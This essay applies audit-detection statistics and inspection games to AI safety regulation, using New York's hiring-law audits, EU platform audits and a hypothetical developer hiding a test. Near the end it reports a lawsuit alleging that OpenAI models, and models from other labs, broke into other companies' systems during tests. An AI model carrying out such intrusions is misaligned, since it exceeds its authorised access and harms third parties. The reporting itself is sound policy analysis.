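New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen people for hiring or promotion. Since July 2023, these employers have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check the tool for bias, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.8. The federal four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, and employers only have to publish the figures.

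New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of that enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies' posted bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Their blog post is for DCI Consulting, which conducts such bias audits itself.

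One in 17 is a detection rate, *d*, of about 6 percent. At that rate, if 30 percent of companies were breaking the law, a clean review would lower the probability that a given company was doing so only from 30 to 29 percent.

The 6 percent is a rough figure, mainly because nobody has confirmed that the 17 problems were violations. If only eight were, including the one the department found, *d* would be 13 percent. If all 17 were, but the Comptroller's staff had found only half of the violations, *d* would be 3 percent. Chance also matters with numbers this small. Even if there were exactly 17 violations and the department caught one, the 95 percent confidence interval for *d* would run from below 1 percent to 29 percent.

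One careless company could also account for several of the 17 problems. If all 17 came from five companies, the department would have caught one violator in five. The share of violating companies caught matters more than the share of problems caught to someone deciding whether to trust a particular employer.

The 32 companies weren't a random sample either. According to Timko and Schmidt, they came from lists of companies known to have published bias audits, compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. An employer that used a covered tool and published no audit could not have been on such a list, so this method could not detect what may be the most common violation.

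The department could have done better with the resources it already had. It had written an "Enforcement Workbook" for these reviews and could ask the city's technology office for help, but according to DLA Piper it didn't follow the workbook or consult the office when judging potential violations. A detection rate therefore depends on the procedure as much as on the people carrying it out, and it can change quickly. By late 2026 the department had a new commissioner and a new analytics division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026).

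The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to investigate all 17 potential violations. Without that investigation, nobody can replace the 6 percent figure with a more reliable one.

The New York department was reviewing published documents, so the figure is a poor guide to what an auditor with access to an AI developer's records would miss. It is more relevant to a state official who, after an Illinois audit, checks the redacted report against the statute, because that job will be much the same as the department's.

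### Complaints that never arrived

The department relied mostly on complaints to find violations, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline by calling and posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool. DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of these calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt note that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

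This test has an advantage over the review of the 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff knew how many complaints they had made, so they could measure the share that went missing without relying on a second reviewer's judgment.

If a quarter of complaints reach the department and its review then catches 6 percent of violations, a complaint about a real violation leads to a finding about 1.5 percent of the time. This estimate assumes that people complain by phone and that a complaint prompts a review no closer than the one the 32 companies received, so the true figure could well be higher. But the low number of complaints was plainly not evidence that employers were complying. An AI regulator that invites tips from developers' employees could run the same test on its own tip line at little cost.

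### Audits that the public never saw

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied whether employers were posting audits. In autumn 2023, they had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (5 percent) had posted an audit.

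The study doesn't show that the 95 percent of employers without an audit were breaking the law. The law applies only if a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts more than any other factor, or overrules other factors, including human judgment. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary of the study, gives the example of a company that uses AI to analyse candidates' voices and body language but gives a couple of other factors equal weight. That company is exempt, and an outsider can't check how it weighs the factors. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit doesn't show whether an employer is violating the law or was never subject to it.

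Their search missed things too. The emails turned up two audit reports that the students had not found.

A year later there were more audits to study, but they still came from few employers. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and by early November 2024 had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. They found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report had found that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law. The law requires a new audit from any employer still using a tool, but the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

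Some of the missing audits seem to have been done but not posted. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners working under the law. According to Wright and colleagues, several of the auditors interviewed had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Interviewees also thought that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall short of the four-fifths rule. Yet in the reports the students found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below the rule's threshold of 0.8. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that, before the study began, took down a report showing low ratios for two groups, though the employer may simply have stopped using the tool.

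Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result. Failing to post costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while posting evidence of possible discrimination could lead to a federal case or private lawsuits that cost far more. Wright and colleagues accept that they can't prove from their data that employers withheld bad results, and the testimony comes from a few auditors recalling their clients.

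Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits they collected. This may be consistent with the students' results, because the students' reports contained about 30 ratios each, and the nine low ones could have been spread over as many as nine of the 13 distinct reports. Employers did publish a fair number of unflattering results, though they may have withheld others.

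Two of these problems should be smaller for frontier developers. The Illinois law's computing and revenue thresholds leave a company less room to decide that it isn't covered. And with perhaps a dozen companies involved, outsiders would notice a missing audit report. But a company could still have discretion over which tests its framework covers. Tarn, for example, could claim that its embarrassing cyberattack test was exploratory research and fell outside its framework. An outsider who saw no such test in the report would then, like the Cornell students, be unable to tell whether its absence was a violation.

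### Gaps inside the published audits

Even a complete set of published audits would have missed some bias, because auditors often lacked the data to find it. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 percent of the audits were missing the race or sex of some applicants, and several were missing it for a large majority of them. Auditors left these applicants out of the ratios.

Suppose a tool advanced 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, it advanced 45 of 150 women and the ratio is 0.6. If all 50 were women whom it advanced, the ratio is 1.27. In general, if a tool selected *s* of the *a* known members of a group, and the group of *x* other applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*).

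Gerchick and colleagues applied these bounds to the published audits and found that 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants were distributed like the known ones, the share fell to 28 percent.

Some audits used data that had little to do with the tool. The law allows auditors to use "test data" when there isn't enough from real applicants, and 16 percent of the reports did so. At least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such an audit can't detect bias in the real tool. One auditor gave tools passing grades on various standards, even when it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

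An audit with good data can also miss disparities if its scope is too narrow. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women were 51.5 percent of the people who registered and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference small enough to be chance. An audit of the kind New York requires would have ended with that comparison. Following candidates through each stage revealed five disparities, including a ratio of 0.786 for women's shortlisting for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time jobs. Enough comparisons will produce some disparities by chance, but these two were too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

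Strictly speaking, the narrow audit missed no violation, because it checked what the rule required. But readers who took it as proof that the agency treated women fairly would have been wrong. Similarly, Tarn's report could give a correct average score for its cyber tests without showing that one score, for planning an attack, was very high.

### Platform audits in the European Union

New York's audits check a few ratios. Auditors of frontier developers will have to make a vaguer judgment, whether a company manages catastrophic risk as it promised. Independent auditors already make similar judgments under the European Union's Digital Services Act. They assess whether the largest online platforms and search engines identify and reduce "systemic risks" to such things as fundamental rights, civic discourse and public health, as the Act requires.

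Albert reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that auditors' opinions on these duties were mostly positive in the first round, which covered 19 services. He found that auditors mostly checked procedure: whether the platform had documented a process for assessing risks, linked each risk to a remedy, and kept its paperwork in order. For example, platforms must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but none of them told its client that it should have done an assessment before a particular launch, because that would have meant deciding what counts as critical.

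A procedural audit can have a high *d* for missing documents but a *d* near zero for bad judgment. Frontier developers face a similar threshold in Illinois, where they must report on each "substantially modified" model. An auditor could verify that Tarn has a policy on what counts as substantial without checking whether last month's update qualified.

Auditors gave no opinion on whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok met their systemic-risk duties, because the European Commission was investigating all four over those duties. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, which conducted 17 of the 19 audits, had advised auditors not to give an opinion in many such cases because, it said, the Commission might hold relevant evidence the auditor hadn't seen. Albert thinks auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. He cites Daniel Holznagel,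 who doubts that the Act allows auditors to withhold an opinion on these grounds.

The group's reasoning is defensible for a single audit, since an auditor who lacks key evidence should say so. But across the industry, it means auditors reach no conclusion about the companies most likely to be in violation. Among the 15 services whose auditors reached conclusions, only X (formerly Twitter) received any negative ones on these duties, a rate of 7 percent. If all four withheld opinions had been negative, the rate would be five in 19, or 26 percent. Anyone compiling audit results for AI developers should count a withheld opinion as missing, not as a pass.

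X's auditor, FTI Consulting, didn't belong to the industry group and gave its opinions despite the Commission's open investigation. It faulted X for failing to assess how its recommendation system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had assessed data risks separately but never produced the assessment. It declined to act on FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and the uncertain meaning of the law. For the second round of audits, X hired BDO, which belongs to the group and withheld its opinion where the Commission was investigating.

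On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching separate transparency duties. When Albert wrote, it had not yet decided whether X had violated its systemic-risk duties. Auditors' opinions, including FTI's negative one on X and the positive ones other platforms received, can't be checked against a Commission ruling until it rules on the platform concerned. Even then, the comparison would be imperfect because the Commission can obtain evidence that auditors never had.

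It is also unclear why X did so much worse than the other platforms. X may have managed its risks worse, or FTI may have been stricter than the other auditors. We can't tell which from FTI's verdict alone. A second auditor's verdict on X might have helped, but BDO didn't give one.

### How to estimate violations and detection together

Inspections of American nuclear power plants raise the same problem. An inspector who reports no violations may have visited a safe plant or missed violations at a dangerous one. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989) used data from more than a thousand inspections by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to estimate how often plants broke the rules, accounting for violations that inspectors had missed. The general approach is called detection-controlled estimation.

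The rate of findings gives only the product of *v*, the probability that a plant is in violation when inspected, and *d*, the probability that inspectors detect a violation that exists. If 20 percent of a plant's inspections yield findings, *v* could be 0.5 and *d* 0.4, or *v* could be 0.25 and *d* 0.8. More inspections of the same kind would measure the 20 percent more precisely without showing which explanation is right.

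Comparing inspectors' results helps estimate how often audits miss violations. Suppose Ann and Bob inspect plants that are equally likely to be in violation. If Ann finds violations in 20 percent of her inspections and Bob in 10 percent, Ann must be twice as likely to detect a violation when there is one. Similarly, if Ann finds violations twice as often at old plants as at new ones, and is equally good at detecting them at both, old plants must be in violation twice as often.

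A statistical model makes all these comparisons at once. The researcher writes *v* as a function of the plant's features, such as its age, and *d* as a function of the inspector's, such as experience. Each inspection then produces a finding with probability *vd* and no finding with probability 1 − *vd*. Multiplying the probabilities of the observed outcomes gives the probability of the whole record, and a computer searches for the parameter values that make this probability as high as possible.

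Feinstein also used a version for counts of violations. The Poisson distribution is the standard model for events that occur independently at a steady rate. If violations at a plant follow this distribution with an average of λ per period, and an inspector catches each one with probability *d*, the number found also follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of λ*d*. Three reported violations could therefore mean that there were three and the inspector caught them all, or that there were six and the inspector caught half.

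Comparing Ann with Bob shows only that her detection rate, *d*, is twice his. Their records fit rates of 0.4 for Ann and 0.2 for Bob if half of plants are in violation, but they fit 0.8 and 0.4 equally well if a quarter are. Researchers need a further assumption to determine the actual rates, and there are several they could use.

The simplest assumption is that the best inspector finds every violation. Ann's *d* is then 1, Bob's is 0.5, and 20 percent of plants are in violation. The IRS's best-examiner adjustment relies on nearly the same assumption. If Ann actually misses half of all violations, the estimate of *v* is half the true value.

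Another option is to assume a specific curve for how features such as age change *v* and *d*. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the curve has to flatten near that limit, and the data may fit some levels of *v* and *d* better than others. The answer then depends partly on the researcher's choice of curve, which is hard to check.

Repeat inspections provide firmer evidence. Bob inspects a plant in March and reports no violations. If Ann finds in June that a valve has been faulty since January, Bob missed it. Feinstein's models allow for violations that persist from one inspection to the next. But the researcher has to know or assume how long violations last, because Bob could not have missed a fault that began in May.

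All versions also depend on how the regulator assigns inspectors. If it sends Ann to the worst plants, some of her high rate of findings will reflect the plants rather than her skill. The basic model also assumes that findings are correct, so an inspector who raises many false alarms looks very skilled. Some features must affect only *v* or only *d*. If plants with experienced managers both break fewer rules and hide violations better, a model that uses management experience only to explain *v* will overstate how much those managers reduce violations.

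When these assumptions hold, the method gives a fairer ranking than a count of recorded violations, which would make a plant with a strict inspector look worse than an equally safe plant with a lax one. Feinstein used the method to rank plants by their tendency to break the rules and to study how detection rates varied.

### Whether a dozen AI developers would be enough

Inspectors found 12,170 safety violations at nuclear plants in fiscal years 1981 to 1986, or about 2,000 a year, according to a GAO report. With one audit a year each, twelve AI developers would produce only 12 results. With a *v* of 0.30 and a *d* of 0.4, one or two of those audits would find a violation. Accumulating a thousand audits would take 83 years, and by then the models and auditors would be very different from today's.

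The method would also fail if each developer kept the same auditor, as 17 of the 19 services under the Digital Services Act did between the first two rounds. A developer could then have many findings because its safety record was poor or because its auditor was strict, as with X after its first audit. Regulators could require developers to change auditors every few years, which would allow some comparisons like the one between Ann and Bob, but still only a handful a year.

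A more practical approach is to have two teams audit the same activities without seeing each other's results. Suppose a regulator draws 240 capability tests from developers' internal records, and 24 of them are missing from the public reports. Each team catches half of the omissions, independently of the other. On average, both teams find the same six, each finds six that the other misses, and both miss the remaining six. The first team finds six of the 12 omissions that the second team finds, so the estimate of the first team's *d* is 50 percent, which matches its true detection rate even though neither team found every omission.

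With only 12 omissions, the 95 percent range for *d* runs from 21 to 79 percent. If both teams examined all 2,400 tests that the twelve developers run in a year, and omissions were equally common, the range would narrow to between 41 and 59 percent. The narrower range would be useful to a regulator, but getting it would mean paying for every audit twice.

Double auditing can't reveal violations that both teams are bound to miss. Suppose the developers had kept another 24 tests out of their internal records. Neither team could find those, so the estimate of *d* would still be 50 percent, even though each team had found only 12 of 48 omissions, or 25 percent. The Comptroller's second look at the 32 companies had the same weakness, because it covered only employers that had posted something.

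A regulator could estimate *d* without paying for a second team by using a method like the test calls to the 311 hotline. A developer could agree with the regulator to leave 20 harmless test results out of a draft report, without telling the auditor. If the auditor noticed that eight were missing, *d* for omissions of that kind would be about 40 percent. This estimate would probably be too high for a developer acting in bad faith, which would take more trouble to hide a test that mattered.

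## How the chance of detection changes what developers do

Tarn's decision to hide a test may depend on how likely an auditor is to notice. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that a rational offender weighs the gain from breaking a rule against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies his idea to training AI models. If developers reason this way too, the violation rate, *v*, depends on the audit probability, *q*, and the detection rate, *d*.

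### When a violation pays

A company that cares only about profit complies if

gain from violating < *q* × *d* × total loss if caught

The total loss is everything a finding would cost the company, including fines, surrendered profits, lawsuits and lost customers. With a *q* of 0.1 and a *d* of 0.4, Tarn has a 4 percent chance of getting caught. If hiding a test gains Tarn $10 million, a finding would have to cost more than $250 million to make compliance the better choice.

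Only the product of *q* and *d* matters, so a yearly audit with a *d* of 0.04 deters Tarn exactly as much as an audit every ten years with a *d* of 0.4. The condition assumes that Tarn is indifferent between losing $1 million for certain and a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million. Managers who dread a large loss would comply at lower penalties. Some managers might not comply even at higher penalties because they expect to leave before the audit.

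### The fines in AI laws

California can collect at most $1 million per violation of SB 53 (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.15*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act has the same limit for a first violation and allows up to $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *Section 1427*, 2026). The Illinois law as enacted has the same two limits as New York's (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 104-0538*). In all three states, the attorney general has to sue to collect the money, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

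According to the European Commission's *Article 101* (2026), a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the EU AI Act's rules can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Tarn has a turnover of $20 billion, its maximum fine is $600 million.

The table shows what a violation would cost Tarn on average if every finding led to the maximum fine.

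| Law | Highest fine | Average cost if *q* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.4 | Average cost if *q* = 1 and *d* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California; first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| Later violations in New York or Illinois | $3 million | $120,000 | $1.2 million |
| European Union | $600 million | $24 million | $240 million |

Suppose hiding the test lets Tarn release its model a week earlier, and the extra week is worth $50 million in profit. That figure is invented, but it is not unreasonably high for a company that takes in about $385 million a week. At a *q* of 0.1, hiding the test pays under all of these laws. The EU fine would start to deter Tarn at a *q* of about 0.21, or roughly one audit every five years.

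The state fines would not deter Tarn even if auditors came every year and never missed anything, because $3 million in fines is less than the $50 million gain. Tarn earns $1 million in revenue every 26 minutes. A court might count one hidden test as several violations, for example an incomplete report and a misleading statement about it. But at a 4 percent chance of detection, it would have to count more than 400 violations before the expected Illinois fines exceeded the gain.

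Actual fines could well be lower than the maximums. An attorney general may decide not to sue, and the Commission must keep its fines proportionate to the gravity and duration of the violation.

Lawmakers considered higher penalties. SB 53's ceiling was $10 million before amendments cut it to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A superseded text of the RAISE Act, which Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) reproduces, also allowed up to $10 million for some violations. California's earlier and unsuccessful SB 1047 tied fines to the cost of the computing power used to train a model, with a ceiling of 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, those ceilings would be $100 million and $300 million. When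 Illinois's law was signed, Attorney General Kwame Raoul said that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

The Illinois ceilings also apply to a developer that skips its annual audit. If Tarn expected an audit to uncover something that would cost it hundreds of millions, it could refuse to have one and pay at most $1 million the first time. The fine would not be the only consequence, because the public would notice the missing report. In the EU, a developer that refuses to give the AI Office access to a model for an evaluation faces the same 3 percent ceiling as one that breaks the underlying rules.

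### A game between a developer and an inspector

Becker's condition takes *q* as given, but regulators decide how often to inspect. Inspections cost money, and a regulator that expects everyone to comply has little reason to pay for them. An inspection game is a mathematical model of this situation, and researchers have used such games to study arms control, tax audits and fare evasion, among other things. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives a version in which an inspection can miss a violation.

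Suppose Tarn gains *g* if it breaks the rule and is not caught. If an inspection catches the violation, Tarn loses that gain and pays a fine, *F*. Each inspection costs the inspector *c*, and each violation caught brings the inspector a benefit, *b*, such as public credit or the satisfaction of preventing harm.

If the inspector always inspected, Tarn would comply, and the inspector could save money by not inspecting. If the inspector never inspected, Tarn would violate, and an inspection would become worthwhile. In the game's only equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, each side therefore chooses at random, with a particular probability.

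Tarn is willing to leave its choice to chance only if violating and complying are worth the same on average. Complying gains it nothing. Violating gains it *g* with probability 1 − *qd* and costs it *F* with probability *qd*. The two are therefore equal when (1 − *qd*)*g* = *qdF*, which gives

*q* = *g* / [*d*(*g* + *F*)]

The inspector must be indifferent too. An inspection catches a violation with probability *vd*, so it is worth *vdb* on average and costs *c*. Setting these equal gives

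*v* = *c* / (*db*)

If the gain is $10 million, the fine is $30 million, the detection rate is 0.5, an inspection costs $1 million and the benefit per catch is $10 million, then *q* is 10/(0.5 × 40), or 0.5, and *v* is 1/(0.5 × 10), or 0.2. The inspector visits half of the time, and Tarn breaks the rule a fifth of the time. In an industry of many developers like Tarn, a fifth would be in violation, and a developer that passed an inspection would still have an 11 percent chance of being in violation.

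This equilibrium exists only if an inspection is worth its cost when the developer is certain to be in violation, and if the developer prefers to comply when an inspection is certain. The fines in the American state laws can be too small to meet the second condition. With a gain of $50 million, a fine of $3 million and a *d* of 0.4, Tarn expects to profit from the violation even when an inspection is certain.

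### Why a higher fine may not reduce violations

Doubling the fine to $60 million lowers the inspection rate from 0.5 to 0.29 and leaves the violation rate at 0.2. Kolokoltsov and colleagues credit this result, a paradox of penalties, to George Tsebelis, who first applied inspection games to crime. The result is consistent with Becker's condition. A higher fine deters violations if *q* is fixed, but in the game *q* falls as the fine rises.

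When the fine first goes up, developers become more cautious. The inspector finds fewer violations per visit, so some inspections no longer repay their cost, and the inspector cuts back. Developers notice that inspections have become rarer and start to take risks again. The process can stop only when inspections just repay their cost, and that happens at the same *v* as before, because *c*, *d* and *b* have not changed.

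The process may also continue indefinitely. Agarwal and colleagues study a similar game, in which one AI model answers questions and another audits its answers, and find that behaviour generally does not settle into the equilibrium. Regulators and developers might likewise repeat a cycle in which a scandal leads to more inspections, a few quiet years lead to budget cuts, and the cuts lead to another scandal.

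The next table shows how other changes affect the equilibrium.

| Change from the example | Inspection rate, *q* | Violation rate, *v* | Inspections with a finding | Chance of violation after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.20 | 10% | 11% |
| Fine doubles to $60 million | 0.29 | 0.20 | 10% | 11% |
| Benefit of a catch doubles to $20 million | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5% | 5% |
| Detection rate rises to 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 10% | 3% |

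Better detection makes a pass more reassuring because fewer developers break the rule and auditors miss fewer of those that do. Yet the share of inspections that end in a finding stays at 10 percent, because in equilibrium it equals *c*/*b*. So compliance could change a great deal from year to year while a regulator reports the same rate of findings.

As at the IRS, the number of violations found also depends on the number of audits. Among 1,000 developers, the inspector would make about 500 visits and find 50 violations before the fine doubled, and make 286 visits and find 29 violations afterwards. Because 200 developers were breaking the rule in both years, the 40 percent drop in violations found would not show that compliance had improved, even if a politician credited the higher fine. Heavy penalties therefore don't necessarily make a developer that passes an audit more likely to be honest.

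### When fines do reduce violations

The paradox arises only if the benefit of a catch, *b*, stays the same when the fine rises. In the version Kolokoltsov and colleagues analyse, the inspector collects the fine and loses as much from an undetected violation as the violator gains, so the benefit of a catch is *g* + *F*. With the numbers above, the violation rate would be 5 percent, and doubling the fine would lower it to 3 percent.

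Penalties collected under Illinois's AI law go into a fund associated with the attorney general, whose office alone can sue for them. That gives the office some reason to pursue larger fines more eagerly than smaller ones. But the attorney general doesn't conduct the annual audits, and the private firms that do cannot accept payment that depends on what they find.

Agarwal and colleagues include a cost that the basic model leaves out, which the auditor bears when the audited party turns out to have behaved properly. Suppose that each inspection of a compliant developer costs the inspector another $1 million in complaints to legislators and lost goodwill. If the original numbers otherwise stay the same, the violation rate at which inspections become worthwhile rises from 20 to 33 percent. A company that complains whenever an inspection finds no violation could therefore make violations safer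 for all developers.

### Announcing the inspection rate in advance

The inspector does better by promising to inspect at a certain rate and keeping the promise. Suppose the inspector in the original example commits to a *q* of 0.51. If Tarn breaks the rule, it has a 25.5 percent chance of losing $30 million and a 74.5 percent chance of gaining $10 million, for an average loss of $200,000. So Tarn complies, as does every developer in the same position. The inspection rate is almost the same as before, but the violation rate falls from 20 percent to zero.

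The mathematician Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that commitment can have this effect. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends his analysis and describes how an inspector might make the commitment credible. The inspector uses a "roulette wheel" or another random device whose odds outsiders can check, instead of deciding case by case. An AI regulator could, for instance, draw developers' names in public and be required by law to inspect those it draws.

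The promise needs this kind of protection because it becomes tempting to break. Once every developer complies, inspectors find no violations, and a legislature looking for savings may want to cut inspections. If developers expect those cuts, they won't believe the promise.

When the inspector can commit to an audit rate, a higher fine is useful again. Doubling the fine to $60 million lets the inspector lower that rate to just over 0.29 without causing any violations, which saves money.

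The annual audits in Illinois fix *q*, the chance of an audit, at 1, but the law doesn't commit auditors to a particular *d*, the chance that an audit detects a violation. If auditors can choose how carefully to look, they and the developers may still adjust to each other's behavior. Years without findings would tempt auditors to check less, and developers that noticed could take more risks.

Commitment also changes what the public can infer from a pass. In theory, every developer that passes in the example is compliant, even though an inspection misses half of all violations. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the calculation about Tarn's incentives, not on the audit. If hiding the test is worth $20 million to Tarn instead of the $10 million the inspector assumed, a *q* of 0.51 no longer deters it. Every developer like Tarn would then break the rule, and half of those inspected would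 pass. A regulator that announces a rate should therefore set it well above the calculated minimum, especially because only the developer knows what an early release is worth.

### When the developer can count the audits

A fixed number of audits creates another problem, because Tarn can see when the regulator has used them all. Von Stengel models an inspector who must spread a set number of inspections over a larger number of periods. An inspection catches only violations in the same period, and the developer sees each inspection.

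Suppose the regulator can inspect Tarn once in four quarters and the inspection catches any violation under way. The gain from a violation is $10 million and the fine is $30 million. Under von Stengel's formula, the regulator has a one in seven chance of inspecting in each of the first three quarters and a four in seven chance of inspecting in the last. The last quarter is the most likely because after an early inspection, Tarn could commit violations for the rest of the year without being caught.

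Even if the inspector commits to this schedule, Tarn complies only while an inspection is still to come. With probability 3/7, the inspection takes place before the last quarter, and Tarn breaks the rule afterwards. If Tarn passed in February, for example, it would know that no further inspection was coming.

Drawing lots separately each quarter would avoid this. If the chance of inspection were slightly more than one in four each quarter, Tarn would never expect to gain from a violation, whatever had happened earlier in the year. The regulator would still make about one inspection a year on average, but its workload would be unpredictable. Tarn would have no inspections in nearly a third of years and, very occasionally, four in one year. Von Stengel suggests a similar arrangement, in which a treaty sets an overall frequency of inspection and a public random device decides the dates.

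As with announced audit dates, the problem is worst for violations that leave no lasting trace, such as switching off safety monitoring for a few weeks.

Von Stengel also finds that the best inspection schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the developer has already committed undetected. This helps a regulator, which can't know that number, but the result holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the developer would have gained from it. EU penalties are tied to a percentage of turnover, so they at least grow with the company, while the flat ceilings in the American state laws are unrelated to the gain.

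### How people behave in the laboratory

People don't play the inspection game quite as the equilibrium predicts. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), the sociologist Heiko Rauhut tested the game in experiments where some participants could steal money from others and inspectors could pay to check for theft. When the punishment was more severe, inspectors checked less, as the theory predicts, but participants also stole less, which it doesn't predict.

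One explanation is that people react to the size of a punishment before they have learned how often anyone applies it. They see the new fine at once but take many rounds to notice that inspections have become rarer. Kolokoltsov and colleagues build their model on such slow learning. Its agents switch strategy when they see others doing better, rather than calculating the best response.

So a higher fine may reduce violations for some time, and perhaps permanently if developers never get a clear idea of the inspection rate. AI developers have more at stake than participants in an experiment and can pay lawyers to study an agency's habits, which could bring them closer to the equilibrium. But they would have very little experience to learn from. With a dozen developers and a 4 percent yearly chance of catching each violator, there would be only about one finding every two years even if they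 all broke the rule.

### Few firms and repeated contact

The inspection game treats the benefit of catching a violation as a fixed number, but that benefit may be smaller for a state with a few very large developers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Officials may worry that punishing such a company would drive it away. If that worry halved the benefit of catching a violation in the original example, the violation rate would double to 40 percent.

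California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI anyway on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack. An elected official can gain more from suing a famous company than from suing an obscure one. Having few firms could therefore raise or lower *b*.

The basic game also has only one round, while regulators and developers deal with each other for years. Before the lawsuit, Bonta's office had opened an investigation, said it was monitoring the wider industry, and served a subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). A developer caught once can expect closer attention afterwards, and in Winston Harrington's model of targeting, the regulator uses this effect deliberately. The prospect of that attention adds to the loss from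 a first finding, so a one-round game understates the deterrent.

### Unclear rules and mistakes

Developers in the model always know whether they are breaking the rule, but real developers may not. SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they "discover" it, and Mondaq notes that the law doesn't define the word. If a developer honestly dates the discovery from the end of its internal investigation and an auditor dates it from the first alarm, raising the fine would not settle which date is correct.

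Developers can also respond to a fine by changing the rule. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) fines a large developer for breaking the safety framework it wrote itself. That framework also describes how the developer decides when it has modified a model enough to need a new report. Tarn could avoid violations by making its framework vaguer, which would lower *v* without making anyone safer.

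Some violations happen by mistake. An employee may forget to add a test to the report, or two teams may each think the other has added it. In these cases no one weighed the gain from the omission against the risk, though a fine can still encourage the company to check its work. The laws make some allowance for mistakes. The EU fines only intentional or negligent violations, and SB 53 exempts misleading statements made in good faith if they were reasonable at the time.

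When some violations are accidental, an industry with more violations could contain less dishonesty. In the original example of the inspection game, inspections are worth making whenever more than 20 percent of developers are in violation. If 25 percent break the rule by accident, the inspector always inspects, and no developer can profit by breaking it on purpose. If only 5 percent break it by accident, another 15 percent can break it deliberately.

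Mistakes are hard to tell from deliberate choices, even when the facts of an incident are public. Bonta says OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI replies that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major lab has identified, as CBS News reports in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into other companies' systems during tests, according to AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*. That supports OpenAI's claim that the problem is widespread, but several companies could have knowingly taken the same risk.

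### Losses larger than the fine

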